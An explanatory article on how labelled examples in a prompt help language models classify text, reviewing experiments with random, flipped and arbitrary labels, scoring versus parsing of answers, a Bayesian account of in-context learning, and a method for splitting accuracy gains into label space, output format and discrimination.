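# What examples in a prompt contribute to text classification by language models: label space, output format and discrimination

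## How a language model classifies text from examples in its prompt

Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories, such as positive and negative for film reviews, or sports and business for news stories. The older method is to train a program on thousands of texts that people have labelled. A large language model can often classify text without this training. The user puts the text into a prompt, usually with an instruction and sometimes with a few labelled examples, and takes the label from what the model writes next. The examples often raise accuracy, sometimes by a lot, but researchers disagree about what they contribute.

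A language model takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To produce text, the software running the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. The prompt is the text the user supplies at the start. A classification prompt ends where the label should go, so that a probable continuation is also an answer.

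A *demonstration* is a text in the prompt with its label. *In-context learning* is doing a task from demonstrations without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training sets). The name comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which tested the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3 with no demonstrations, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100. *Zero-shot* prompting uses no demonstrations.

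### What a demonstration conveys

Here is a zero-shot prompt for sentiment:

```
Classify the sentiment of the review.

Review: it's a charming and often affecting journey.
Sentiment:
```

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, gave language models almost exactly this prompt. One two-sentence reply gave the label as "Positive" and explained that the words "charming" and "affecting" indicate a positive feeling. For a different review, the same instruction produced no label, only a comment that the sentence expressed "a complex and thought-provoking opinion towards the film".

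With demonstrations, the prompt becomes:

```
Classify the sentiment of the review.

Review: works - mostly due to its superior cast
Sentiment: positive

Review: own placid way
Sentiment: negative

Review: it's a charming and often affecting journey.
Sentiment:
```

(Long and colleagues used five demonstrations; two are enough to show the idea.) The reply was now the single word "positive".

The second prompt shows that the labels are "positive" and "negative", and apparently not "neutral" or "mixed". This set of permitted classes is the *label space*. The prompt also shows the *output format*, which is one lower-case word with no explanation. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses "format" for the layout of each demonstration as a text followed by its label, for which *pairing format* is a clearer name. Finally, the prompt shows which text gets which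 label, and so might improve *discrimination*, the choice of the right label among the valid ones. For example, many readers would call the fragment "own placid way" neutral or even mildly approving, but the demonstration shows that the people who labelled the reviews did not. A model seems to need no such help with the "charming" review, because the zero-shot reply already gave the right sentiment, along with an explanation.

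The label in each example carries all three kinds of information in the same word, which makes it hard to tell which contribution matters. Writing "negative" after a review names a class, shows how to spell it and records a judgement about that review. To separate the three, researchers either deliberately corrupt one and measure how much performance drops, or examine the model's answers and sort the improvements by type. The effects they can detect depend a good deal on how they read those answers.

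### Two ways of reading an answer

In *candidate scoring* the model never writes anything. The researcher lists the permitted labels, looks up the probability that the model gives to each one as the continuation of the prompt, and takes the highest. With a list of permitted labels $\mathcal{C}$, demonstrations $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_k, y_k)$ and a new text $x$, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{y \in \mathcal{C}} P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x).$$

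In zero-shot classification, the prompt has no demonstrations, and the predicted label is the candidate $y$ with the highest $P(y \mid x)$. Suppose that after "Sentiment:" a model gives probability 0.40 to "The", 0.06 to "positive" and 0.02 to "negative". Candidate scoring returns "positive" because it compares only the two labels, even though the model would most likely have started a sentence with "The" when generating freely.

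Comparing the probabilities of labels of different lengths tends to favor the shorter ones, because a longer label's probability is a product of more factors. Brown and colleagues mostly compared the likelihood per token. On a few datasets they instead divided each option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:", which corrects for options that are common phrases anyway. *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for zero-shot classification, removes the length problem by giving every label a one-letter code. Min and colleagues also use what they call the channel method, which reverses the calculation and computes the probability of the text given each label. This method, too, can only return a label from the list.

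*Free generation* is closer to how people use these models. The model writes a reply, and a parser, usually a short script that searches for the label words, extracts a label from it. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, write the parser as a function $\phi: V^* \to Y \cup \{\bot\}$, which maps any string of tokens to either a label or the symbol $\bot$ for failure. The measured score therefore depends on $\phi$ as well as on the model.

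Free generation can fail in two ways that have little to do with misjudging the text. An *out-of-space* answer names a class that is not on the list, or no class at all. In the experiments of Long and colleagues, one model labelled a news story about John Kerry's presidential campaign "Politics", a sensible category that the dataset lacks. An *out-of-format* answer gives a permitted class in words the parser doesn't recognise. The parser missed "Hate Speech" in a hate-speech task where the label was "hate", and "No Entailment" in a task where it accepted "non-entailment" and "not entail". Any other answer is *valid*, whether right or wrong. The distinctions are somewhat unclear in practice. For example, "Business and Economy (specifically, Technology and IPOs)" passed as valid for a story about Google's share offering, although it touches on two of the four permitted classes.

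Neither failure can occur under candidate scoring, because the researcher's list fixes the label space and there is no written reply for a parser to misread. So an experiment with candidate scoring cannot measure any benefit that demonstrations bring by turning unusable answers into usable ones. Demonstrations can still help by shifting probability among the permitted labels, and the label words they contain may contribute to that shift.

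The parser's share of the error varies widely. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) describes a security-log classifier in which the script searched for the field name "THREAT_TYPE" while the model wrote "Threat Type". The script silently dropped the prediction and scored it as a misclassification. Dwivedi and Soni found that a better parser raised Llama 3.3 70B's measured score on news classification by up to 206 per cent. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared rule-based scoring with judgements of each answer's meaning for 36 models, using prompts without demonstrations. On multiple-choice questions, the rules understated the accuracy of Qwen-3 32B by 23.8 points, almost entirely because the extracted answer did not match the reference word for word, but they were almost exactly right for the Gemma-3 models. *ABCD* (2026) reports that about 98 per cent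 of outputs followed the instructed format for most of the models it tested. Format errors are probably a small problem for a recent model given a clear instruction, but evaluators should check the replies before assuming so.

A tight limit on reply length can cut off a model that reasons at length before it states its choice. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), this happened in roughly 95 per cent of the responses from two reasoning models. The study then let the models finish and extracted their choices with a second call that constrained the output to a fixed schema. This raised the share of responses with a readable choice to between 96 and 100 per cent.

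### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A *base model* has only been trained to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Given a question, it may well continue with another question, because questions often follow one another in text. An *instruction-tuned* model has been trained further to follow instructions and give helpful replies. Its politeness, explanations and occasional refusals come from this further training.

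Candidate scoring suits base models better than instruction-tuned ones. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the most probable option letter at the first token with the answer that an instruction-tuned model then wrote. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, the two differed 35.3 per cent of the time for Llama2-13b-chat and 10.2 per cent for Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2. The Llama model's accuracy was 47.6 per cent by the written answer and 40.2 per cent by the first token, while the Mistral model's accuracy was nearly the same by either measure. Wang and colleagues tested only the first token, so their result does not directly show that scoring whole label words is unreliable, though they call for the same check there.

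They also found that an example meant to show only the output format changed how often the model chose a particular answer. For questions from opinion surveys, they added a dummy example to the prompt, with placeholders for the question and options, that ended in "Answer: C". The first-token choice of Llama2-70b-chat was then C about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 32.1 per cent under a plain instruction to begin with a letter.

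The two studies that come up repeatedly in later disputes differ in both how they obtain a model's answer and whether the models were instruction-tuned. Min and colleagues applied candidate scoring to models without instruction tuning, though one of them, MetaICL, had extra training in using demonstrations. Long and colleagues used free generation with four instruction-tuned models. The name "GPT-3" refers to the base model in the first study and to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an instruction-tuned successor, in the second. Where the findings diverge, it is not obvious which of these differences is responsible.

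### Gold, random, flipped and arbitrary labels

The most common way to test whether the pairing of texts and labels matters is to change the labels in the demonstrations but not the texts. Correct labels are called *gold* labels. The table shows the two demonstrations above under each treatment.

| Kind of label | "…superior cast" | "own placid way" |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | positive | negative |
| Random (one possible draw) | negative | negative |
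| Flipped | negative | positive |
| Arbitrary | foo | bar |

*Random* labels are drawn without regard to the text. They still show the label space and the output format, but they carry no information about which label belongs to which text. In a two-class task, about half of them will be correct by chance. If one class is much more common than the other in a dataset, drawing the labels with equal probability also changes how often each one appears, so Min and colleagues ran a second version in which they drew labels in their true proportions.

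*Flipped* labels are consistently exchanged, and it is easy to mistake them for a more extreme kind of random label. They are nearly the opposite. Anyone who sees sixteen reviews with every label reversed can work out the rule and recover the gold labels exactly. For two equally common classes, if a fraction $a$ of the labels is correct, the information that each label carries about the true class, in bits, is

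$$I(a) = 1 + a \log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a).$$

This is 1 at $a = 1$, falls to about 0.19 at $a = 0.75$ and to 0 at $a = 0.5$, then rises to 1 again at $a = 0$. Labels that are always wrong are therefore as informative as labels that are always right, provided the reader notices that they are always wrong.

Min and colleagues and Long and colleagues both create incorrect labels by picking at random among the other classes. With two classes, this flips every label, so a wrong label still identifies the correct class. With four equally common classes, a wrong label only rules out one class, which gives $\log_2(4/3)$, or about 0.42 bits, of information, compared with 2 bits from a gold label. Experiments with "incorrect labels" therefore differ considerably between datasets with different numbers of classes.

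Experiments with random labels and with flipped labels also test different things. If accuracy holds up under random labels, the model doesn't need the correct pairing of texts and labels, but it might still use that pairing when it is given. Flipped labels contradict what the model has already learned about words like "charming". A model that ignores the pairing will keep its accuracy, while one that follows it perfectly will fall far below chance, for instance from 95 per cent to 5.

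*Arbitrary* labels are meaningless words or symbols, used consistently. Recognising that a review is favourable does not help a model to answer "foo" unless it has learned from the demonstrations that "foo" goes with favourable reviews, so accuracy above chance is evidence that it learned from the pairing. This test works only if the labels are used consistently. Min and colleagues also tried random English words as labels (such as "unanimity" and "wave"), but they paired them with the texts at random, so there was no mapping to learn.

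### The datasets

Long and colleagues used all nine datasets in the table, and Min and colleagues used six of them, each with two classes. The last column gives the number of texts on which Long and colleagues evaluated their models.

| Dataset | What the model classifies | Labels | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | positive, negative | 872 |
| RTE | Pairs of sentences: does the first imply the second? | entailment, non-entailment | 277 |
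| WNLI | The same question, built on ambiguous pronouns | entailment, non-entailment | 71 |
| MRPC | Pairs of news sentences: do they mean the same? | equivalent, non-equivalent | 408 |
| Medical Question Pairs | Pairs of medical questions: do they mean the same? | equivalent, non-equivalent | 610 |
| Tweet Hate | Tweets | hate, non-hate | 1,000 |
| Hate Speech 18 | Posts from a white supremacist forum | hate, non-hate | 1,000 |
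| AG News | News stories | world, sports, business, science and technology | 1,000 |
| TREC | Questions, by the type of answer they call for | abbreviation, entity, description and abstract concept, human being, location, numeric value | 500 |

The label words are a convention, and studies vary them. For MRPC, one of Min and colleagues' templates uses the labels "equivalent" and "not_equivalent", and another uses "True" and "False". Both templates have the same label space despite the different wording.

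The datasets also differ in how easily a model could guess the labels without demonstrations. "Positive" and "negative" are obvious labels for sentiment, but the six TREC classes are hard to guess from the instruction "identify the type of this question". In the experiments of Long and colleagues, one model without demonstrations classified "How far is it from Denver to Aspen?" as an information request, which is accurate but not a TREC class. With demonstrations, it answered "numerical value". Demonstrations can therefore add much more information about the label space on TREC than on SST-2, and an average over the nine datasets hides this difference. Scores on WNLI are also noisy because it has only 71 texts. A single answer changes accuracy by 1.4 points, and chance alone can easily shift a score by five or six.

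## The view that examples specify the task and do not teach it

Min and colleagues replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones, and performance fell by only a few points. If the demonstrations had taught the model which texts deserve which labels, random labels should have made them useless. Min and colleagues concluded that a language model mostly learns the link between, say, favourable reviews and the word "positive" during its original training. On this view, the demonstrations specify which task the user wants by showing what the texts look like, which labels are available and how texts and labels alternate.

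Min and colleagues think their models do not learn new tasks from demonstrations, if learning means capturing the correspondence between the texts and labels in the prompt. If learning also includes adapting to the texts, labels and layout, the models do learn, because their predictions improve.

### Direct and channel inference

The study tested six language models, from GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters (weights), to GPT-3, with 175 billion. It used each model in two ways, giving twelve combinations. Of the 26 datasets, 16 were for classification and 10 for multiple choice, such as science questions and sentence completion. Each prompt contained 16 randomly chosen demonstrations, and the researchers ran the tests with five different draws. Because of limited resources, they used only six datasets and three draws for the two largest models, GPT-3 and fairseq 13B. They measured accuracy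 on multiple choice and macro-F1 on classification. Macro-F1 scores each class by its false alarms and misses and averages over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Both ways of using a model are forms of candidate scoring. *Direct* inference is the ordinary form, and *channel* inference is the reversed one, which uses the probability of the text given each label. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) introduced it for prompting in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, starting from Bayes' rule:

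$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every label $y$, so it cannot affect which label wins. If all labels are also equally likely in advance, only $P(x \mid y)$ matters. With demonstrations, each label now comes before its text, and the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{y \in \mathcal{C}} P(x \mid y_1, x_1, \dots, y_k, x_k, y).$$

A direct model classifies a text such as "A three-hour cinema master class" by comparing the probabilities that "It was great" and "It was terrible" follow it. A channel model compares the probabilities of the text following each verdict. The choice makes a large difference for small models. With 16 demonstrations, GPT-2 Large averaged 58.9 per cent on the film reviews of SST-2 with the direct method, not far above guessing, and 85.0 per cent with the channel method. The 2021 paper attributes the advantage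 to stability, since channel results vary less with the wording of the labels and with which examples are drawn.

The later study's design favours the view that demonstrations specify the task, because its default prompts contained no instruction. A zero-shot prompt for hate speech was a tweet and a line break, after which the researchers compared "hate" with "non-hate" as continuations. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the task was about hate speech, so only demonstrations could specify it. Min and colleagues also tried hand-written templates, some of which pose a question ("True or False?"), and random labels again did little harm.

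### What random labels cost

Replacing gold labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points across the twelve combinations. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. For most combinations, demonstrations with random labels were still clearly better than no demonstrations. Conventional training on labelled data would fail completely if the labels were random.

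Part of the loss came from drawing the labels with equal probability. When Min and colleagues drew them in their true proportions, the loss for channel GPT-J (a 6-billion-parameter model) shrank from 5.0 to 3.5 points. They also varied the number of demonstrations from 4 to 32. Random labels usually lowered performance by 0.8 to 1.6 points, though the drop was 4.4 points in one case with four demonstrations. Using more than eight demonstrations hardly helped, even when the labels were correct. This fits the view well, because a few examples are enough to show what the labels are, while someone learning a difficult distinction would benefit from more.

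A harsher test used only wrong labels. MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large with extra training, kept 92 per cent of its gain from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice. GPT-J kept 97 per cent in multiple choice but lost nearly 10 points in classification, so it must have been using the pairing of inputs and labels to some extent. Three of the five classification datasets had two classes, so the wrong labels there were flipped labels. Yoo and colleagues based a rebuttal on results of this kind.

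The averages also hide large differences between datasets. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news sentences, and the losses on a few hate-speech datasets were larger than usual too. One of the financial sentences reports that a company did not disclose a purchase price, and its gold label is "neutral". An annotator could reasonably have chosen another label, so examples may matter more where the labels follow a convention that the model cannot predict.

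Another reason some of the small losses are weak evidence is that three of the direct combinations (GPT-2, GPT-J and fairseq 6.7B) were not significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets. Random labels can do little to lower accuracy that is already near chance, so these combinations reduce the average loss without showing much about what demonstrations do. Min and colleagues acknowledge the problem and put less weight on these models in the rest of their analysis.

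A more recent replication, *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), supports this view less than its summary suggests. Random labels lowered accuracy in one of its experiments, although Liu writes that they barely hurt. In that experiment, three models classified descriptions of animals as dog, cat, bird or fish after eight demonstrations. Accuracy was 78 to 92 per cent with correct, balanced labels and 45 to 73 per cent with random ones. With four classes, a random label is right only a quarter of the time. When all the labels named the same wrong class, accuracy was 12 per cent or less.

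### Removing one component at a time

If the correct pairing contributes so little, something else in the demonstrations must account for the gain. Min and colleagues distinguished four components: the pairing of each text with its correct label, the kind of text, the set of labels, and the layout of text followed by label. They built prompts that lacked one or more of them.

| Demonstrations contain | Text–label layout | Task's labels | Task's kind of text | Correct pairing |
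|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task texts, gold labels | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Task texts, random labels | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Unrelated sentences, random labels | yes | yes | no | no |
| Task texts, random English words | yes | no | yes | no |
| Labels only | no | yes | no | no |
| Task texts only | no | no | yes | no |

They ran these prompts on MetaICL and GPT-J, using both inference methods, with five classification and four multiple-choice datasets.

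To test whether the kind of text matters, Min and colleagues replaced the demonstration texts with sentences from a news corpus, roughly matched in length to the text the model had to classify. A demonstration for the financial task might now consist of a description of a colour lithograph, followed by "neutral". In three of the four combinations of model and method, scores were 3 to 16 points lower than with task texts and random labels. The exception was direct MetaICL, whose scores barely fell. Direct GPT-J did worse on multiple choice with these demonstrations than with none. Min and colleagues suggest that texts of the right kind help because they make the prompt more like the documents in the model's training data, where one passage usually resembles the next.

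To test the set of labels, one experiment kept the task texts but replaced the labels with random English words, as many as there were classes. The direct models scored 5 to 16 points lower than with random labels from the real set, while the channel models lost 0 to 2 points and sometimes improved. This difference makes sense given how the two methods work. The scoring still compared the real labels, so a direct model had to choose between "positive" and "negative" after seeing words like "unanimity" and "wave" in the label position, whereas a channel model never has to predict a label.

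Liu measured that expectation directly. When the eight demonstrations carried nonsense labels drawn from five strings, such as "foo" and "vex", four models put 42 to 67 per cent of their probability on those five strings. The right answer, "dog", got less than 0.2 per cent. Models seem to treat whatever appears in the label position as the list of options, even if it makes no sense.

The last two rows of the table test the layout. A prompt with only the texts, or only the labels, did about as badly as a prompt with no demonstrations, or worse. The labels-only result is surprising because that prompt contains every label the model needs. Apparently the labels help only when they appear where an answer would go, at the end of an example that the model can imitate. Another variant supports this reading. Min and colleagues filled every demonstration with the text to be classified, followed by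 a random label. The result was far worse than with most other demonstrations, even though the text was as relevant as possible. They think the repeated text starts to look like a separator between labels, which destroys the layout.

### Where the 95 per cent figure comes from

The most striking number in the study is that models can keep up to 95 per cent of the benefit of demonstrations without any correctly labelled text. It refers to a share of the improvement:

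$$\text{share kept} = \frac{s_{\text{variant}} - s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{gold}} - s_{\text{none}}},$$

where $s$ is the score with the altered demonstrations, with none, and with gold-labelled ones. If a model scored 30 without demonstrations and 50 with gold labels, keeping 95 per cent of the gain would mean scoring 49. Direct MetaICL kept 95 per cent in classification and 82 per cent in multiple choice when its demonstrations were unrelated news sentences with random labels.

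MetaICL is an unusual model, however. In *MetaICL*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) further trained GPT-2 Large on a large collection of tasks, each laid out as a series of examples. At every step they picked a task, joined $k+1$ labelled examples from it into one sequence and trained the model to produce the final label. The prompts had no instructions or task-specific templates. The model had therefore been trained extensively on exactly the layout that the later study used, on tasks that did not overlap with the test datasets.

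The training was meant to teach MetaICL to recover the meaning of a new task from its examples. But MetaICL was even less sensitive than the other models to how inputs were paired with labels, and random labels lowered its performance by only 0.1 to 0.9 points. Min and colleagues hypothesise that this kind of training encourages models to use the simplest cues available, and that the layout is easier to use than the pairing. The training tasks also kept their original label words, which probably contributed. If a model can already identify the task from the words "entailment" and "non-entailment", learning which example has which label does little to improve its predictions during training.

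The 95 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to language models in general. Direct GPT-J, which had no such training, lost a good part of its performance when unrelated sentences replaced the task texts. Better evidence for the view comes from channel GPT-J, which kept 87 per cent of the gain in classification and 75 per cent in multiple choice when the task texts were paired with random English words instead of correct labels. In practice, someone with unlabelled texts can attach random labels to a few of them and get most of the benefit of real demonstrations, at least on tasks like these.

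### Locating a task the model has already learned

The idea behind this interpretation predates the experiments. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that examples mostly locate a task among those a model has already learned. They tested translation from French to English, where a few sentence pairs cannot teach anyone French. A bare prompt with the names of the two languages and a colon after each scored 33.3 BLEU (a measure of overlap with a reference translation) on the larger of two GPT-3 models. A prompt with ten examples in the style of the original GPT-3 tests scored 27.9. Adding one example to the bare prompt lowered its score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as the start of a continuing story.

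This shows that a model may need no examples for a task it can already do. It is less clear that examples add nothing, since the original GPT-3 tests reached 38.3 with 64 examples, a condition Reynolds and McDonell could not reproduce. Min and colleagues accept the idea of task location but reject the suggestion that demonstrations are unnecessary. They consider demonstrations the easiest and least ambiguous way to tell a model what to do.

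Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a mathematical theory in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They start from the observation that a document usually sticks to one subject and style. To predict its next word well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading. They call this hidden property a *concept*. A concept might be "short biographies", in which a name tends to lead to a nationality, or "film reviews with verdicts". The prediction is then an average over all concepts, weighted by how well each fits the prompt:

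$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

The first factor inside the integral is what the model would predict if it were sure of the concept. The second is how probable the concept is, given the prompt. Demonstrations work by concentrating this second factor on the right concept. For a rival concept $\theta$ and the right one $\theta^*$, the weight of the rival after $n$ demonstrations changes by the factor

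$$\frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)}{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta^*)} = e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)},$$

where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per demonstration. If $r_n$ settles at a negative value, the rival disappears exponentially fast. For instance, if it makes each demonstration half as probable as the right concept does, 16 demonstrations reduce its relative weight by a factor of 65,536.

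Prompts do not look like ordinary documents, which makes the right concept harder to infer. A list of examples can jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi" in a way that a biography would not. Xie and colleagues prove that the right concept can still be inferred if each example carries more information about it than these unnatural joins destroy. Predictions then approach the best possible as the number of examples grows. Every word of an example adds to this information, including the words of the input text, so longer examples help.

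A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab uses the theory to explain the experiments with random labels. It argues that these labels remove only one source of evidence about the concept, and that the texts, the set of labels and the layout still help the model identify it. Once the model has identified the concept as "film reviews with verdicts", it can apply the link between praise and "positive" that it learned in training.

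The theory can accommodate the result, but it needs an extra assumption to predict it. Suppose the sentiment concept gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, and random labels contradict it in 8 of 16 demonstrations. A rival concept, "reviews with coin-toss verdicts", then makes the observed labels nearly 600,000 times more probable. A strict Bayesian would stay with the sentiment concept only if documents with coin-toss verdicts were extremely rare in the training text, or absent from it. This assumption is probably true.

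The formal proof also assumes that a mixture of hidden Markov models generates the training documents, and that the model fits them perfectly. To test the theory under approximately these conditions, Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text built from five concepts. In-context learning emerged, and it improved with more and longer examples. It failed when the training text contained only one concept. It also failed when the prompts used concepts absent from training, as one would expect if examples can locate a task but not teach one.

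Large models can sometimes learn an unfamiliar pairing of inputs and labels from the examples in a prompt. The Stanford post describes an experiment by Frieda Rong in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to apply unnatural labels, such as "animal" for sports and "sport" for vegetables. The post suggests that a concept could have several parts, so a model might combine a familiar task with a familiar operation such as swapping labels. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any new task can be described as a combination of old parts.

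Other researchers have questioned whether the process is Bayesian. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Roughly, the property requires that a learner's predictions not drift on average as it reads more examples sampled from those predictions. Liu objects that varied nonsense labels match no coherent concept, so a Bayesian model should fall back on sensible answers like "dog". That objection seems weaker, because most people who saw eight descriptions followed by labels like "foo" and "vex" would also expect another nonsense string, and a concept in the sense of Xie and colleagues can include what fills the label position.

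A version of the view without the Bayesian mathematics is still current. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, calls it "prior refinement", meaning that demonstrations adjust a classifier the model already has. With eight correct demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 92.5 per cent accuracy on SST-2 and gave the same answer as without demonstrations 89.8 per cent of the time. "Refinement" describes that result well, but it fits less naturally with the same model's results on pairs of Quora questions, where the task is to decide whether both ask the same thing. Accuracy rose from 40.6 to 78.4 per cent, and only 34.9 per cent of the answers matched those given without demonstrations. The demonstrations may have corrected a wrong guess about the task, or they may have taught the model where to draw the line between similar and identical questions. Tests that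 use only correct labels cannot distinguish these explanations.

### Two meanings of "format"

Min and colleagues conclude that format is crucial, and Long and colleagues also give demonstrations much of the credit for regulating format, but they mean different things by "format". Min and colleagues mean the pairing of texts with labels, which they tested by leaving out one or the other, whereas Long and colleagues mean the format of the output. Candidate scoring rules out errors in output format, so the importance of pairing is not evidence that demonstrations improve the wording of answers.

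The earlier study reports its closest result to such evidence under another name. Replacing "positive" and "negative" with random English words such as "unanimity" and "wave" removes both the classes and the words that express them from the demonstrations. The 5 to 16 points that direct models lost with random words therefore combine the effects of label space and output format. An experiment could separate the two by keeping the classes and changing only the words, for example by using "favourable" and "unfavourable" in the demonstrations and then scoring "positive" and "negative".

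## Counting the contributions of label space, output format and discrimination

Long and colleagues, who titled one version of their paper *Decomposing Label Space, Format and Discrimination*, instead left the demonstrations intact and compared a model's answers to each text with and without them. An answer that changes from "Politics" to "world" has moved into the label space. If the change is from "sports" to "world", both answers are valid labels and only the choice of label differs. The researchers counted these kinds of changes separately to score each contribution.

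From these scores, Long and colleagues conclude that demonstrations mostly regulate the label space and output format, and do little to improve discrimination. The method is arithmetically sound, but it probably understates the contribution of discrimination, and some of the published figures are inconsistent.

### From sorted answers to three terms

The study used ChatGPT (the June 2023 version of gpt-3.5-turbo), the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Each model classified every test text twice, once with only a short instruction and once with five demonstrations added. The parser, a script with a list of accepted wordings, then sorted the replies into valid, out-of-space and out-of-format answers, of which only valid answers could be correct.

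The next step is to follow each text from the first run to the second. Write $V$, $S$ and $F$ for valid, out-of-space and out-of-format, and $N$ for the number of texts. The label-space term counts the right answers gained when out-of-space answers become valid, minus those lost by movement the other way:

$$\text{label space} = \frac{n^{\text{right}}_{S \to V} - n^{\text{right}}_{V \to S}}{N}.$$

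Here "right" describes whichever of the two answers is valid. The term for output format has the same form:

$$\text{output format} = \frac{n^{\text{right}}_{F \to V} - n^{\text{right}}_{V \to F}}{N}.$$

Discrimination covers the texts with a valid answer in both runs. It is the number of answers that went from wrong to right, minus the number that went from right to wrong:

$$\text{discrimination} = \frac{n^{\text{wrong} \to \text{right}}_{V \to V} - n^{\text{right} \to \text{wrong}}_{V \to V}}{N}.$$

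All three terms divide by the total number of texts, including those with invalid answers, so they are in the same units as accuracy.

### Why the terms must add up

The sum of the three terms is exactly the change in accuracy. To see this, let $r_i$ be 1 if the answer to text $i$ is right without demonstrations and 0 otherwise, and let $r_i'$ be the same for the answer with demonstrations. Then

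$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i' - r_i).$$

Each text starts in one of three categories and ends in one of three, so it makes exactly one of nine moves. The sum therefore splits into nine parts:

- For texts that are valid both times, $r_i' - r_i$ is 1 if the answer went from wrong to right, −1 if it went from right to wrong, and 0 otherwise. These add up to the numerator of the discrimination term.
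- For texts that go from out-of-space to valid, $r_i = 0$, so they contribute the number that are right afterwards. For texts that go from valid to out-of-space, $r_i' = 0$, so they subtract the number that were right before. Together these are the numerator of the label-space term.
- The moves between out-of-format and valid give the numerator of the output-format term in the same way.
- The remaining four moves start and end with an invalid answer. Both $r_i$ and $r_i'$ are 0, and these texts contribute nothing.

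This covers all nine moves, which proves the identity. It holds for any set of answers, as long as the same script determines both which answers are valid and which are right. It also holds for averages over several runs. It doesn't hold for macro-F1, the measure that Min and colleagues used for classification, because macro-F1 is not an average over texts.

### An example with 100 texts

Suppose that without demonstrations a model gives 70 valid answers (50 of them right), 20 out-of-space answers and 10 out-of-format answers. The table shows how these counts might change when we add demonstrations to the prompt.

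| Without demonstrations | With demonstrations | Texts | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| valid | valid | 68 | 49 | 50 |
| valid | out-of-space | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| valid | out-of-format | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| out-of-space | valid | 18 | 0 | 14 |
| out-of-format | valid | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| invalid | invalid | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | | **100** | **50** | **72** |

In the first row, 5 answers went from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong, so discrimination contributes 5 − 4 = 1 point. Label space contributes 14 − 1 = 13 points. Output format contributes 8 points, because the answer that became out-of-format was already wrong. The three contributions add up to 22 points, which equals the rise in accuracy from 50 to 72 per cent.

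On these figures, demonstrations seem to have barely improved discrimination, but 22 of the 27 newly valid answers are right. If the task has two equally common classes, random guessing among the permitted labels would get only 13 or 14 of them right.

### Where the method hides discrimination

When demonstrations turn an invalid answer into a correct one, the method attributes the whole gain to label space or output format, even though the new answer has to name the correct class and not just a permitted one. This is reasonable for an answer like "No Entailment" if only the wording changes, because the model had already picked the class. It is less reasonable if the answer changes to "entailment" and that is correct, because the gain still counts as output format even though the answer now means the opposite. When the original answer was outside the label space, there is often no earlier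 choice of class to compare with.

The problem is largest when few answers are valid to begin with. On TREC, where the task is to classify questions by type, demonstrations raised Mistral's share of valid answers by 76.6 points, so at most 23.4 per cent were valid without them. The discrimination term can only reflect the questions that already had valid answers, and it came to 1.8 points, while label space came to 57.0. About three-quarters of the newly valid answers were right. Guessing evenly among the six classes would have made about one in six right, which would have added about 13 points. The other 44 points or so of the label space term depend on choosing the right class, although Mistral may already have been able to do that and only lacked the list of classes.

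The discrimination term also has a selection effect, because it covers only texts with valid answers in both runs, and these are probably easier than average. If a model responded to a review only with a comment about a "complex and thought-provoking opinion", a few labelled examples seem likely to help it decide, yet the method leaves that review out of the term. Dwivedi and Soni similarly warn about scores that cover only valid answers, since the failures may not be spread evenly across the classes.

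### The parser's part in the result

The border between format and discrimination also depends on which wordings the script accepts. Long and colleagues, for example, treat "none-entailment" as out-of-format. If the script accepted it, more of the zero-shot answers would be valid, the output-format term would shrink, and any later change in those answers would count towards discrimination.

Dwivedi and Soni's two parsers show how large this effect can be. Their original parser could not read Llama 3.3 70B's answers for 19.5 per cent of news stories when the prompt had no examples and 76 per cent when it had five. With the improved parser, the failure rates were 0 and 2 per cent. The counting method would have attributed the original parser's results to output format, as though the examples had made the model word its answers badly. With the improved parser, the output-format term would be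 close to zero. Macro-F1 still fell from 0.91 to 0.79, and nearly all of that fall would count as lost discrimination. It is not clear exactly why the original parser failed, since the printed code looks for the label anywhere in the reply and should have found "World" in the sample reply that it supposedly missed.

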